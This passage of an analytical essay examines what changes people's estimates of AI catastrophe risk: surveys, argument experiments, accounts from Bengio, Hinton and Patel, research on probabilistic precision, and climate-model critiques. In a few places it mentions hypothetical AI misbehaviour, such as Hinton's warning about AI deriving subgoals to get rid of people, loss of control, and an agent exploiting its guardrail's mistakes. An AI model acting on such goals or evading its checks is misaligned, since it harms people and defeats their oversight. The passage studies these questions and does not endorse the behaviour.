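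People also use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. The News International describes it as AI helping scientists to build its successors, which already happens. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves it for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely on its own, and says that this has not happened yet. Anthropic also reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025, but code is only one input to research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes common measures because existing data, mostly from benchmarks, may not reflect how much research AI has automated.

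Outside researchers have begun to get better access. METR spent three months inside Anthropic assessing how much AI had accelerated the company's work. Patel (2026) explains his own change of mind in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, and cites METR's conclusions as evidence that AI is already speeding up progress dramatically.

In November, Patel hosted a discussion between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario and one of Carlsmith's most pessimistic reviewers. Patel reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they agreed on much more than he had expected. They disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Erdil put it at about 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%. Both thought the difference was not huge and that civilization needs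 a plan either way.

They at least gave probabilities for the same event. But whether that event happens depends on several quantities in the growth models and on a deadline. Erdil might have said 20% because he thinks returns to research are below 1, as his estimate from chess suggests, because he expects a shortage of computing power, or because he thinks AI will take longer to master research. His median date for full automation is 2040, so timing probably explains much of his doubt. If so, even a perfect measurement of σ might barely narrow the gap between their probabilities.

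## What does change people's estimates of AI risk?

Theorems and growth models have hardly changed how worried people are about AI, so something else must have moved the several prominent figures who have publicly changed their minds. Three small studies asked people for their views just before and just after an argument about AI risk, and all three presented the argument in ordinary speech or prose.

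### An evening at Harvard

In March 2026 about 180 people came to a public lecture at Harvard on the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares, who had given Carlsmith's argument a probability of over 77%, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

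In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) report that 89 people answered the same survey before and after the event. It asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The median's rise from 50% to 70% overstates how persuasive the evening was. People chose from seven ranges, and the two medians are the midpoints of neighbouring ranges, 40–60% and 60–80%. A few people near the middle of the group can therefore shift the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times.

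| Earlier exposure to the arguments | People | Moved up | Same | Moved down | Mean change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 6 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 |

The remaining attendee had heard nothing about the subject before and also moved up. Of those who had heard a little, 60% moved up and none moved down, while none of the ten self-described experts moved up. Most likely, the newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time and the others had already taken them into account. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts got more out of the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

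The study had no comparison group, and the speaker and his interviewer wrote it. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times more likely if attendees tended to move up than if they were equally likely to move up or down. This rules out random ticking but not a wish to agree with the speaker, which they acknowledge as a possible influence. Nobody asked the audience again a month later.

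The audience was unusual too. Its median estimate was already 50% before Soares spoke, whereas AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. People who choose to attend a talk about a book with that title may be easier to persuade than others.

Newcomers also became more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale. Across the audience, people who raised their estimates also tended to gain confidence, which Kestin and Soares take as a sign of real belief change. It may be, but someone swayed by the speaker's skill would also report a higher estimate and more confidence.

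### Written arguments and the public

Written arguments had a weaker effect. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a 2024 poll of about 570 Americans, conducted in four rounds. Each person estimated how likely very advanced AI was to drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it, read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was, and then estimated the likelihood again.

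In the first round, which showed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 did not change them. The main round of 500 people left out the counterarguments, and 20% raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% did not change them. If those shares apply to all 500, about 100 people raised their estimates and 75 lowered them. Even if the arguments had no effect, a gap that large would occur by chance roughly one time in fifteen.

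So the counterarguments may have mattered more than the arguments, although the first round was small and the comparison is between separate rounds. At Harvard, Kestin also raised counterarguments, and the estimates still went up. But Soares was there to answer him, while the poll's readers saw the counterarguments without a reply.

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. It was presented as a reason to think AI might threaten humanity, but its only point was that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Two of the real arguments did worse than the decoy at raising estimates, and only two were rated more compelling. Some of the changes in estimates in this poll therefore had nothing to do with reasons to think AI is dangerous. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 but cut their estimate from 26% to zero.

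The response format also changed the answers. People who used a slider raised or lowered their estimates much more often than people who typed a number or pressed a button, probably because it is hard to set a slider to the same spot twice. People who pressed buttons gave substantially lower initial estimates. The buttons included "under 1%" and "1–5%", which AI Impacts thinks made small answers seem more acceptable. By the same reasoning, the Harvard survey may have pushed answers up, since five of its seven ranges were above 20%.

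The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of experts' credence in extinction, while readers had started with a median of 11% and a mean of 24%. Anyone who deferred to the experts should have lowered their estimate. A number in an argument can thus move readers' estimates towards it even when the argument is meant to alarm them, and Carlsmith's original 5% might have had the same effect on this audience.

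### Experts and five minutes of reading

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 people with graduate training, publications or work experience in AI. Most of the 1,090 people he emailed had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after reading a short text.

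Participants read randomly assigned texts. Some read the AI researcher Stuart Russell on the danger of AI with the wrong goals, some read Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, and some read a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another of Carlsmith's reviewers. The rest read a *Wired* news article that mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction.

Opinions moved slightly towards concern, but the change was not statistically significant, and the alarming texts had much the same effect as the news article. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the study could have detected only a large effect. It doesn't show that arguments never move experts, but few of these experts can have changed their minds much in five minutes.

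Readers rated Russell's text the most plausible. Field concludes that experts received expert-backed pieces slightly better than alarmist scenarios or journalism, though the differences were not significant. The argument from expert opinion failed in the poll, but the two results are compatible because the poll's readers were told what experts believed, while Russell gave his reasons.

Some of the complaints are more informative than the ratings. One reader objected to naive extrapolation from a graph, and another compared the reasoning to predicting human-level intelligence from the number of transistors on a chip. Because the argument used numbers, these readers could reject something specific, which helps to clarify a dispute even if no one changes their mind.

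### Does learning the arguments make experts worry?

Field also asked respondents how well they knew some AI safety ideas. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. (In his abstract, Field says 21% had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it well or fairly well.) Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to think that people overstate catastrophic risks (correlation −0.23).

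The pattern is clearer for scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with it agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research rather than from disagreeing with its premises.

Learning the vocabulary of AI safety may make some people more worried, but worry could equally lead people to learn the vocabulary. Someone who is already worried about AI has more reason than a sceptic to read about safety. People who found the arguments weak may also have stopped reading before they got to the technical terms.

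A few safety researchers could produce much of the correlation by themselves. They made up about 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship where Field did the survey. On the five-point scale for whether people overstate the risks, they averaged 1.57, about 1.75 points below everyone else. Suppose they also scored 2 points higher for knowing about instrumental convergence, on a scale from 0 to 4 with a standard deviation of 1.3. The standard deviation of the other answers was 1.19, so the difference between the two groups would alone give a correlation of

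−(0.09 × 0.91 × 2 × 1.75) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19,

even if knowing the idea made no difference to anyone within either group. The safety researchers' averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so they probably come from just seven people.

The link was also absent before the Harvard talk, when attendees who knew the subject well gave much the same estimates as those who did not. Testing whether learning the ideas causes concern would require teaching them to a randomly chosen half of a group of experts and then comparing the two halves. Field came close to this in the part of his study that used random assignment, where he found no significant effect.

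### What people say changed their minds

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on neural networks, gave an unusually detailed account of his thinking about AI risk in a 2023 piece, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He writes that he read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before it came out in 2019 and understood its argument about losing control of advanced AI. He still believed that AI research was on a good course, and human-level AI seemed to him decades or centuries away.

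OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Bengio first looked for its failures, but within a month or two he was impressed. GPT-4 reasoned even better, apparently without any new principle. He now expected human-level AI in 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence. He started reading more about AI safety and concluded that nobody knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

The argument had been available to him for more than three years, but it became urgent only when he saw the evidence. The evidence would not have been enough without the argument, since a chatbot that reasons better than expected could just as easily be good news. LeCun saw the same systems arrive and does not think that today's AI poses catastrophic risks, according to Goldman (2026) in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*. A study that tests a text by itself would miss this kind of delayed effect. For example,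 Field's readers might remember Russell's excerpt when some future system surprises them.

Hinton changed his mind at about the same time. In May 2023 he told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were at least 30 to 50 years away, and no longer thought so. He also made an argument about such machines that Bengio found persuasive. Digital systems can copy what they learn from one to another, while people have to explain it in speech, at about 39 bits a second. At that speed it would take 13 years to pass on a modest neural network with a billion 16-bit weights, while two computers with a fast connection can do it in seconds. On this view, an AI that used only the principles of human intelligence would soon be more capable than any human.

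This argument is quantitative, but it is very short and readers can follow it without a theorem. Hinton's case for the danger itself is also informal. In September 2026 he warned that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", a remark that Ma (2026) uses as a headline in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Hinton was describing instrumental convergence, the claim Turner and colleagues tried to prove, in words a non-specialist could follow.

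The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more recently. Until a few months before November 2026, he thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He now expects it by 2030. Patel gives a lot of weight to AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, he recalls, AI models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in the autumn of 2026 AI solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions that each carry a $1 million reward, in 88 hours.

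Patel argues that patient search through well-defined problems should be worth even more in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a method works. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions, and answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability.

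People draw different conclusions from what they see. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) opens with a reader who uses AI at work every day and reports seeing nothing like the progress Patel describes. Patel had argued for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities and are less useful as a result.

These accounts are weak evidence of what caused the changes. People often don't know why they came to believe something, and a new discovery is a more respectable reason to give than a colleague's alarm or tiredness. Patel had also spent three months debating the question with other people. Bengio writes about his young grandchild as well as GPT-4, and warns that his own thinking is probably still biased. The accounts are also subject to selection bias, because people who saw ChatGPT and stayed calm had no change of mind to write about.

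### Sooner is not the same as more dangerous

Patel's essay is about when superintelligence will arrive, so someone could accept all of it and still expect AI to be safe. The chance of a catastrophe by some date is roughly the chance that powerful AI arrives by then, multiplied by the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it arrives.

Suppose someone puts the second figure at 10%, and thinks there is a 10% chance of powerful AI by 2035 and a 90% chance by 2100. Their estimate of the risk is then 1% by 2035 and 9% by 2100. After seeing AI solve a famous problem, they raise their chances of powerful AI to 80% by 2035 and 95% by 2100. Their estimate of the risk rises to 8% by 2035, but only to 9.5% by 2100. The same change of mind would therefore look large in a survey that asked about 2035 and small in one that asked about 2100.

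In practice the two factors are connected, since an early arrival leaves less time to learn how to control AI. This is why Bengio's new timeline frightened him. Unlike Patel, he also reached a separate conclusion about danger, that nobody yet knew how to control AI.

Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil kept the two questions apart in their November discussion. Patel lists their dispute about an intelligence explosion before 2029 separately from the crux of how well people should expect to be treated by AIs that are far more numerous and capable than they are. They discussed whether it matters that present systems mostly seem nice. Even rapid advances in mathematics have no obvious bearing on that question.

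### A change of mind that began with mathematics

Bengio has since become more hopeful, and he credits formal work. In January 2026 he told Goldman that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" over the past year. When 80,000 Hours asked him that spring why, he said it was mostly because of the mathematics he had been doing for about eight months.

The work concerns what Bengio calls Scientist AI, a system that learns to make honest predictions and has no goals of its own. Developers could use it to check the actions of other AI systems, and later build an agent on top of it. Bengio sets out mathematical conditions under which such a system would be vanishingly unlikely to achieve, of its own accord, any goal that is both harmful and difficult. By "difficult" he means that an untrained network with random settings could achieve the goal only by incredible luck.

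Bengio starts from the fact that an untrained network can't do much harm. It would have to learn to be dangerous, but the training penalizes every step away from honest prediction, and a built-in guardrail estimates the probability of harm. An agent trained separately from the guardrail might learn to exploit its mistakes, so Bengio would train the two together and keep the agent from optimizing strongly where the guardrail is unsure.

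Like Turner's theorem, the result applies only to systems that meet its conditions. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that early versions probably won't meet all of them. He also admitted to Goldman that few of the researchers and organizations worried about catastrophic risk share his optimism.

Bengio is the clearest case of an expert who credits formal work with changing his estimate of AI risk, and the work made him less worried. But he wrote the mathematics himself, based on intuitions he had held for almost two years, and making them precise gave him more confidence in them, much as Schelling corrected his own idea of a spiral of fear by working out the equations. A reader of the proof might not change their estimate as much. Bengio also runs LawZero, the nonprofit developing Scientist AI, and he concedes that the wish to feel good about their work biases everyone, including him.

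The mathematics reduced only some of Bengio's fears, because it covers AI that does harm by itself, not people who use AI to do harm. He now thinks a small group using AI to seize lasting power is probably a more likely catastrophe than loss of control, partly because he sees a way to prevent loss of control. If he gave one estimate for all AI catastrophes, it might have fallen much less than his optimism about control would suggest.

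### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No study appears to have compared how formal and informal versions of the same AI risk argument affect experts. Field's experts read only informal texts, and Carlsmith's reviewers read only a formal argument. Field reports that Vael Gates found, in interviews with about 100 AI researchers in 2022, that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material to philosophical material. This is some reason to expect a formal version to persuade them more, though they could prefer technical material without being persuaded by it.

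A simple experiment could test whether formalizing the argument changes experts' minds. Researchers could randomly assign experts to read Carlsmith's six premises with their probabilities, the same case as an essay, or an article on an unrelated topic. The essay would need to include the same overall probability. Otherwise, any difference might be due to the number rather than the format, as may have happened with the 5% in the AI Impacts poll. Experts would estimate the risk before reading, immediately afterward and some months later. They would also name the premise they most doubted, to test whether formalization clarifies where they disagree.

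Such a study would need more people than Field had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, researchers need about 175 people in each, or 525 across all three groups. If invited experts finish the reading at the same rate as Field's did, researchers would need to invite about 6,600. This is quite feasible, since 2,778 AI researchers answered the 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares used for comparison.

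## Do numbers and equations make people overconfident?

Researchers in other fields have tested experimentally how people react to numbers and equations. They have given people the same probabilities in words or in numbers, and added an equation to a scientific abstract to see whether readers judged the abstract more favorably.

Vague words can mislead decision-makers. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%. They wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success", and he took this to mean that the odds were good. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) retell the story in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* and note that intelligence agencies still prefer words. In 2007 the US National Intelligence Council, worried about false precision, explained that numerical ratings "would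 imply more rigor than we intend".

### Reading someone else's number

Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested whether numbers make people overconfident. They studied 407 national security officials, most of them senior American military officers, and 3,017 members of the public surveyed online. In one experiment, participants read about proposed operations such as a hostage rescue or a drone strike. A random half saw the probabilities in words and the other half in numbers. Everyone then rated, on seven-point scales, their support for the operation and their support for waiting for more information.

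The online participants supported the operations less when they saw numbers, by 0.45 points on average. If numbers created an illusion of rigour, they should have made people more willing to act and less interested in waiting. In one group of 199 officials, support fell from 5.33 to 4.52 and willingness to wait rose from 3.14 to 4.11. In the main group of 208 officials, support fell by only 0.10, which was not statistically significant.

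The two groups of officials differed less than these averages suggest. The 199 read only one scenario, a hostage rescue with middling odds. In that scenario, support fell by 0.92 in the main group and by 0.81 among the 199. The main group also read about a drone strike and aid to local forces, where numbers made little difference.

It is not clear that the numbers made anyone more careful, because they may have implied worse odds than the words did. In the rescue scenario, analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were in a certain compound and "very likely" that soldiers could get them out alive if so. The researchers converted each phrase to the middle of its official range, which gave 65% and 80%, or a 52% chance of success overall. But Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser cite an earlier review of how people use these phrases, which puts "likely" at 69% and "very likely" at 85%, or a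 59% chance overall. The difference is larger for the risk of harming civilians. "Unlikely" would have become 35% under the same conversion, but people usually take it to mean about 16%. Someone who read the words could therefore reasonably have thought the plan was better than someone who read the numbers did.

Both versions also warned that the analysts' judgements were subjective and rested on incomplete information, so the experiment did not test numbers without a warning. Carlsmith gave his readers a similar warning, but a headline that quotes his 5% may leave it out. The experiment also measured decisions, not credences. People who saw numbers felt slightly more confident in their choices, though this could easily be chance. The results are good evidence against the fear that a percentage makes people reckless, but they don't rule out subtler kinds of false precision.

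### Producing a number of your own

In the other experiment, participants supplied the probabilities themselves. Most questions were about facts, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014, and a few were forecasts. A random half of the participants answered in percentages, and the rest chose from seven phrases ranging from "remote" to "almost certain". Together they made 61,901 estimates.

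Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser scored the answers with the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement is true, 0 if it is false). Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. A person who picks the right side 70% of the time averages 0.21 if they always claim to be 70% sure. If they always claim to be 95% sure, they average about 0.27, which is worse than answering 50% to everything.

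The researchers converted both groups' answers to the same seven values to compare them. Officials who had used numbers scored 14% worse than those who had used words, and online participants scored 11% worse. They did worse because their answers were more extreme. The officials' estimates averaged 26 percentage points from 50% when they used numbers, compared with 19 points when they used words.

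The size of this effect depends on what participants meant by the phrases. "Remote" officially covered everything up to 14%, but some participants may have used it only for things they considered nearly impossible. When the researchers scored the phrases by their usual meanings, the gaps shrank to 6% for officials and 4% for the online group, but both remained statistically significant.

Weaker judges seemed to account for most of the problem. Without the worst-scoring quarter of participants, the gaps were 5% and 3%, and the better half showed no significant difference. This comparison probably overstates how safe numbers are for good judges, because if using numbers makes some people score badly, excluding the low scorers also removes the people whom numbers harmed most. Testing participants' skill before the experiment would have avoided this bias.

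The difference between reading a probability and assigning one matters for anyone who builds a risk model. Carlsmith's reviewers assigned probabilities, usually six each, and the model then multiplied them. Suppose a pessimist would put 69% on each of six premises and an optimist would put 31%, both 19 points from 50%. Multiplied together, these give totals of 11% and 0.09%, a ratio of about 120. If both people exaggerate as much as the officials did when they used numbers, they will write 76% and 24%. Their totals become 19% and 0.02%, a ratio of about 1,000. Putting numbers on the premises could therefore make two camps look much further apart than they are. An interactive model with sliders carries the same risk, because every reader uses it to assign probabilities.

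### What rounding throws away

Friedman, Baker and colleagues found that using words instead of numbers also has a drawback. They studied 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, the tournament that first identified superforecasters. Between 2011 and 2015, 1,832 people gave numerical forecasts on 380 questions, such as who would win an election or whether North Korea would test a nuclear bomb by a certain date.

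The researchers rounded each forecast to the middle of a range and rescored it. With three ranges, for "low", "moderate" and "high" confidence, a forecast of 95% becomes 83%. With two, roughly the precision an analyst conveys by writing "we judge that", it becomes 75%. The table shows how much rounding increased the Brier score on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven official phrases | Three levels | Two levels |
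|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained, working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

The superforecasters' losses look large partly because their scores were so close to zero. A correct forecast of 95% scores 0.0025, and rounding it to 75% multiplies the score by 25. An agency that consistently uses the seven official phrases loses little, mainly because the phrases at either end cover only about 5 percentage points each. With seven equal ranges instead, the superforecasters' median loss rose from 1.7% to 10.2%.

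Detail at the ends of the probability scale is especially relevant to AI, since sceptics usually put the risk of catastrophe at a few percent or less. When the researchers replaced every forecast between 0 and 14% with the middle of that range, the superforecasters' Brier scores got 32% worse on the median question, while scores for forecasters as a whole got slightly better. Most people's small probabilities thus contained little reliable detail, so it matters little whether an ordinary forecaster says 2% or 6%.

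This study can be reconciled with the experiment in which people who used numbers did worse. That experiment reduced everyone's answers to seven values, so the extra detail in numerical answers couldn't improve their scores. A rough comparison of the two studies suggests that an untrained person gains less than 1% in accuracy from the detail and loses at least 4% by exaggerating. Superforecasters have much more to gain from the detail, and they had already forecast well for a full year.

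After Friedman, Baker and colleagues controlled for overall accuracy, numeracy and education did not predict who could make fine distinctions. An hour of training in probability helped, and they could be fairly sure of this because the tournament assigned the training at random. The study is limited as evidence about AI risk because the forecasters were volunteers, none of them answered in words, and they made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed. Forecasts for 2100 may contain far less useful detail.

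### Two minutes of training

Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 estimates by 1,894 officials from more than forty countries. When they gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 57% of the time. About two-thirds of the officials would have scored better by answering 50% to every question.

Officials who answered in words were also overconfident. Statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. Friedman concludes that using words instead of numbers makes little difference to the main findings. This qualifies the earlier experiment, since numbers may add to overconfidence but plainly do not create it.

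The officials also tended to overestimate the chance that whatever statement they were asked about was true. Some estimated the chance that the Islamist group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, while others estimated the chance of the reverse. The average answers to such a pair should add up to 100%, but across the survey they added up to 110%. A bias of this size would raise or lower the risk estimate from a formal AI risk argument, depending on whether the argument asks about steps toward catastrophe or ways of surviving. Someone who considers each of Carlsmith's six premises a toss-up but writes 55% would raise the estimated chance of catastrophe from 1.6% to 2.8%. Doing the same with the four survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues would lower the estimated chance of destruction from 6.25% to 4.1%.

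About two minutes of training reduced the officials' overconfidence. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group read that earlier participants had been far too sure of themselves. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the others, and nearly all of the improvement came from giving less extreme answers. But 0.274 is still worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

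Friedman advises officials to treat something that seems unlikely as having a chance closer to 40% than 10%. That fits his survey, in which statements given a 10% chance were true 32% of the time. But this correction doesn't carry over directly to AI risk. The survey didn't measure how often events like AI extinction happen, so it doesn't justify raising an estimate of 1% to 40%. Model builders could still borrow his method by testing people on questions with known answers and showing them their results before asking about AI.

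### An equation that made no sense

Formal arguments often contain equations as well as numbers, and readers may be impressed by equations they cannot follow. Eriksson (2012), in *The nonsense math effect*, asked 200 people with postgraduate degrees to rate the research in two abstracts from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among foragers and the other about how a prison record affects job applications. He added a sentence with an equation to one abstract, chosen at random. The equation came from a paper on reaction times and had nothing to do with either subject.

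| Field of degree | People | Average rating advantage from the equation |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | +3.0 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | +6.6 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | +13.9 |
| All | 200 | +4.7 |

The increases were statistically significant for the humanities and social science group, for the "other" group and for the whole sample. The result for people with degrees in mathematics, science or technology is compatible with anything from a drop of about 6 points to a gain of about 3, so any boost in that group was probably small. Experience of reading research did not seem to reduce the effect, since people who had read more than 100 research reports were at least as impressed by the equation as those who had read between 10 and 100.

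Eriksson suspects that people without mathematical training are in awe of mathematics, but he did not test this explanation. People who choose technical degrees may differ from others in ways besides their training. He also measured how highly people rated the research, not whether they believed its conclusions. And his equation was deliberately meaningless, while a relevant equation gives a careful reader something to check.

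A similar finding has not held up well. *Blinded with science* (Tal and Wansink, 2014) reported that trivial graphs and formulas made people more likely to believe that a product worked. Dragicevic and Jansen ran four replications for *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?* (2017) and could not reproduce the result. Their experiments gave some support to a less worrying explanation, that a chart helps readers understand how well a drug works. Those replications tested charts, so they are only indirect evidence against Eriksson's result, but his result comes from a single experiment with a modest average effect.

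### Do equations put readers off?

Equations could also stop people from engaging with an argument. Fawcett and Higginson (2012), in *Heavy use of equations impedes communication among biologists*, counted the equations in 649 papers on ecology and evolution from 1998 and the papers' citations by other researchers up to 2011. Each additional equation per page was associated with 22% fewer citations. For equations in the main text, the drop was 28% overall and 35% for citations from non-theoretical papers. Equations in an appendix made no difference.

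Critics objected. In *Do not throw equations out with the theory bathwater*, Gibbons (2012) reanalysed the data, allowing the effect of equations to differ between journals. He found evidence that in *The American Naturalist*, which publishes more theory, papers with more equations were cited more. He also suggested that biologists may be less interested in theory, which would reduce citations of theoretical papers however they were written. In *No evidence that equations cause impeded communication among biologists*, Fernandes (2012) pointed out that citations do not measure understanding. For example, thousands of papers cite a popular tool for comparing genetic sequences, yet researchers routinely misread its output.

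The size of the effect is also doubtful because the published figures suggest that the 22% applies to a hypothetical paper with no pages. Fawcett and Higginson let the effect of equations vary with paper length, and the estimated penalty shrinks as papers get longer. For a ten-page paper, their rounded coefficients give 0.78 × 1.02¹⁰ ≈ 0.95, or about 5% fewer citations. The same calculation reduces the 35% for non-theoretical citations to about 21%. The change with length was not statistically significant, so these smaller figures are uncertain too.

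Physicists are a better comparison for AI researchers because they use mathematics all the time. Kollmer, Pöschel and Gallas (2015), in *Are physicists afraid of mathematics?*, examined 2,000 articles from *Physical Review Letters* and concluded from their graphs that equations had no significant effect on citations. Higginson and Fawcett (2016), in *Comment on ‘Are physicists afraid of mathematics?’*, ran a formal analysis of the same data and found 6% fewer citations for each additional equation per page. Kollmer and colleagues replied that year that the data were very noisy and that a correlation would not show that equations reduce citations. They are right about causation, but noisy data can still contain a real pattern, and a statistical test is a better way to find one than looking at graphs.

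Readers may admire an equation but avoid the paper it appears in, or assume that a technical argument is rigorous without working through it. The equations then neither change their minds for good reasons nor clarify the dispute. Fawcett and Higginson recommend explaining the essential equations in ordinary prose and moving the intermediate steps to an appendix. That seems sensible for AI risk arguments even if equations have only a small effect on citations, because readers have to understand the assumptions to find out which one they reject.

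### Would AI researchers react in the same way?

None of these studies specifically recruited AI researchers. Most have technical training, so Eriksson's results suggest that an equation alone would not impress them much, and the physics data suggest that equations would put off only a few of them. Officials and journalists with degrees in law or the humanities may be more easily impressed, and they often bring arguments into public debate.

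Technical training is less likely to protect AI researchers from overconfidence when they make their own estimates. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser found no sign that numeracy explained why people who used numbers did worse. In the forecasting tournament, practice and training in probability mattered more than education. An AI researcher who has never had forecasts scored may be excellent at judging whether an alignment method works and still write 90% where 70% would be right. On most questions about AI catastrophe, researchers will not get the feedback that could correct this overconfidence.

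## When do risk models claim more precision than their evidence supports?

Someone who writes 90% where 70% would be right can at least see that the number is their own judgement. When a computer model with dozens of equations produces the number, readers may not notice how many judgements went into it. Economists have argued for years about this problem in models of the social cost of carbon, the harm in dollars from emitting one more ton of carbon dioxide.

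### Pindyck's charge against climate models

Pindyck (2013) argued in *Climate Change Policy* that we learn "very little" about climate policy from integrated assessment models, and that the "perception of knowledge and precision" they create is illusory. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) summarized his main reasons and replied to people who thought he had been too harsh.

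One reason risk models overstate their precision is that modellers can get almost any result by choosing the inputs. Nordhaus estimated the social cost of carbon at $11 a ton and Stern at more than $200, mainly because they used different discount rates. The US government's working group chose a 3% discount rate because all its members could accept it. Scientists are also unsure how much the planet will eventually warm if carbon dioxide doubles, because this depends on feedbacks that nobody can measure well.

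Pindyck is most critical of the damage function, the equation that converts warming into lost output. Nordhaus's model multiplies world output by

1/(1 + π₁T + π₂T²),

where T is the warming in degrees Celsius and π₁ and π₂ are constants. According to Pindyck, no theory or data support this form, and a version with T³ would be just as defensible. Suppose π₁ is zero and we choose π₂ so that 3°C of warming costs 3% of output. With T², warming of 6°C then costs 11% and warming of 10°C costs 26%. With T³, the costs are 20% and 53%. At 1.5°C the two versions differ by less than half a percentage point, so experience of mild warming can hardly tell us which one to use.

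Modellers often respond to this sort of uncertainty by drawing the inputs at random thousands of times, as Bates did with Carlsmith's premises. Pindyck thinks this gains nothing if the modeller also has to invent the probability distributions. He tried three plausible distributions for future warming with the same mean and variance, and the estimated value of preventing that warming differed greatly between them. Drawing π₂ at random also leaves the exponent in T² unchanged, so it can't show how the results would differ with T³.

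Finally, he objects that the models provide no information about a climate catastrophe, which he considers the main reason for strict policy. He proposes asking experts about catastrophe directly. In his example, they might give a 20% chance of losing 10% of output in fifty years, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half, for an expected loss of 7.5%. Dividing the present value of avoiding such losses by the emissions cuts needed to avoid them gives a rough social cost of carbon.

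This is still a model, as Pindyck says, but anyone can see that its inputs are opinions. He expected climate scientists and economists to agree on such inputs fairly easily, at least within a range. The experience with AI makes that look optimistic, because AI experts have answered direct survey questions about catastrophe for years and remain very far apart.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Martin Weitzman argued that a tiny and poorly understood chance of disaster can outweigh everything else in a cost-benefit analysis, including the discount rate. He called this result the dismal theorem.

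It starts from the idea behind η in the Ramsey rule, that an extra dollar is worth more to poorer people. If η is 2, a dollar is worth 10,000 times as much to someone with a hundredth of today's consumption. The amount that people today should give up to provide one certain extra unit of consumption in the future is therefore

β ∫ e^(−ηy) f(y) dy.

Here y is the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's, f(y) is the probability density of each value of y, and β allows for pure time preference. In a disaster, y is a large negative number, which makes e^(−ηy) enormous. The total stays finite only if f(y) shrinks faster than e^(−ηy) grows.

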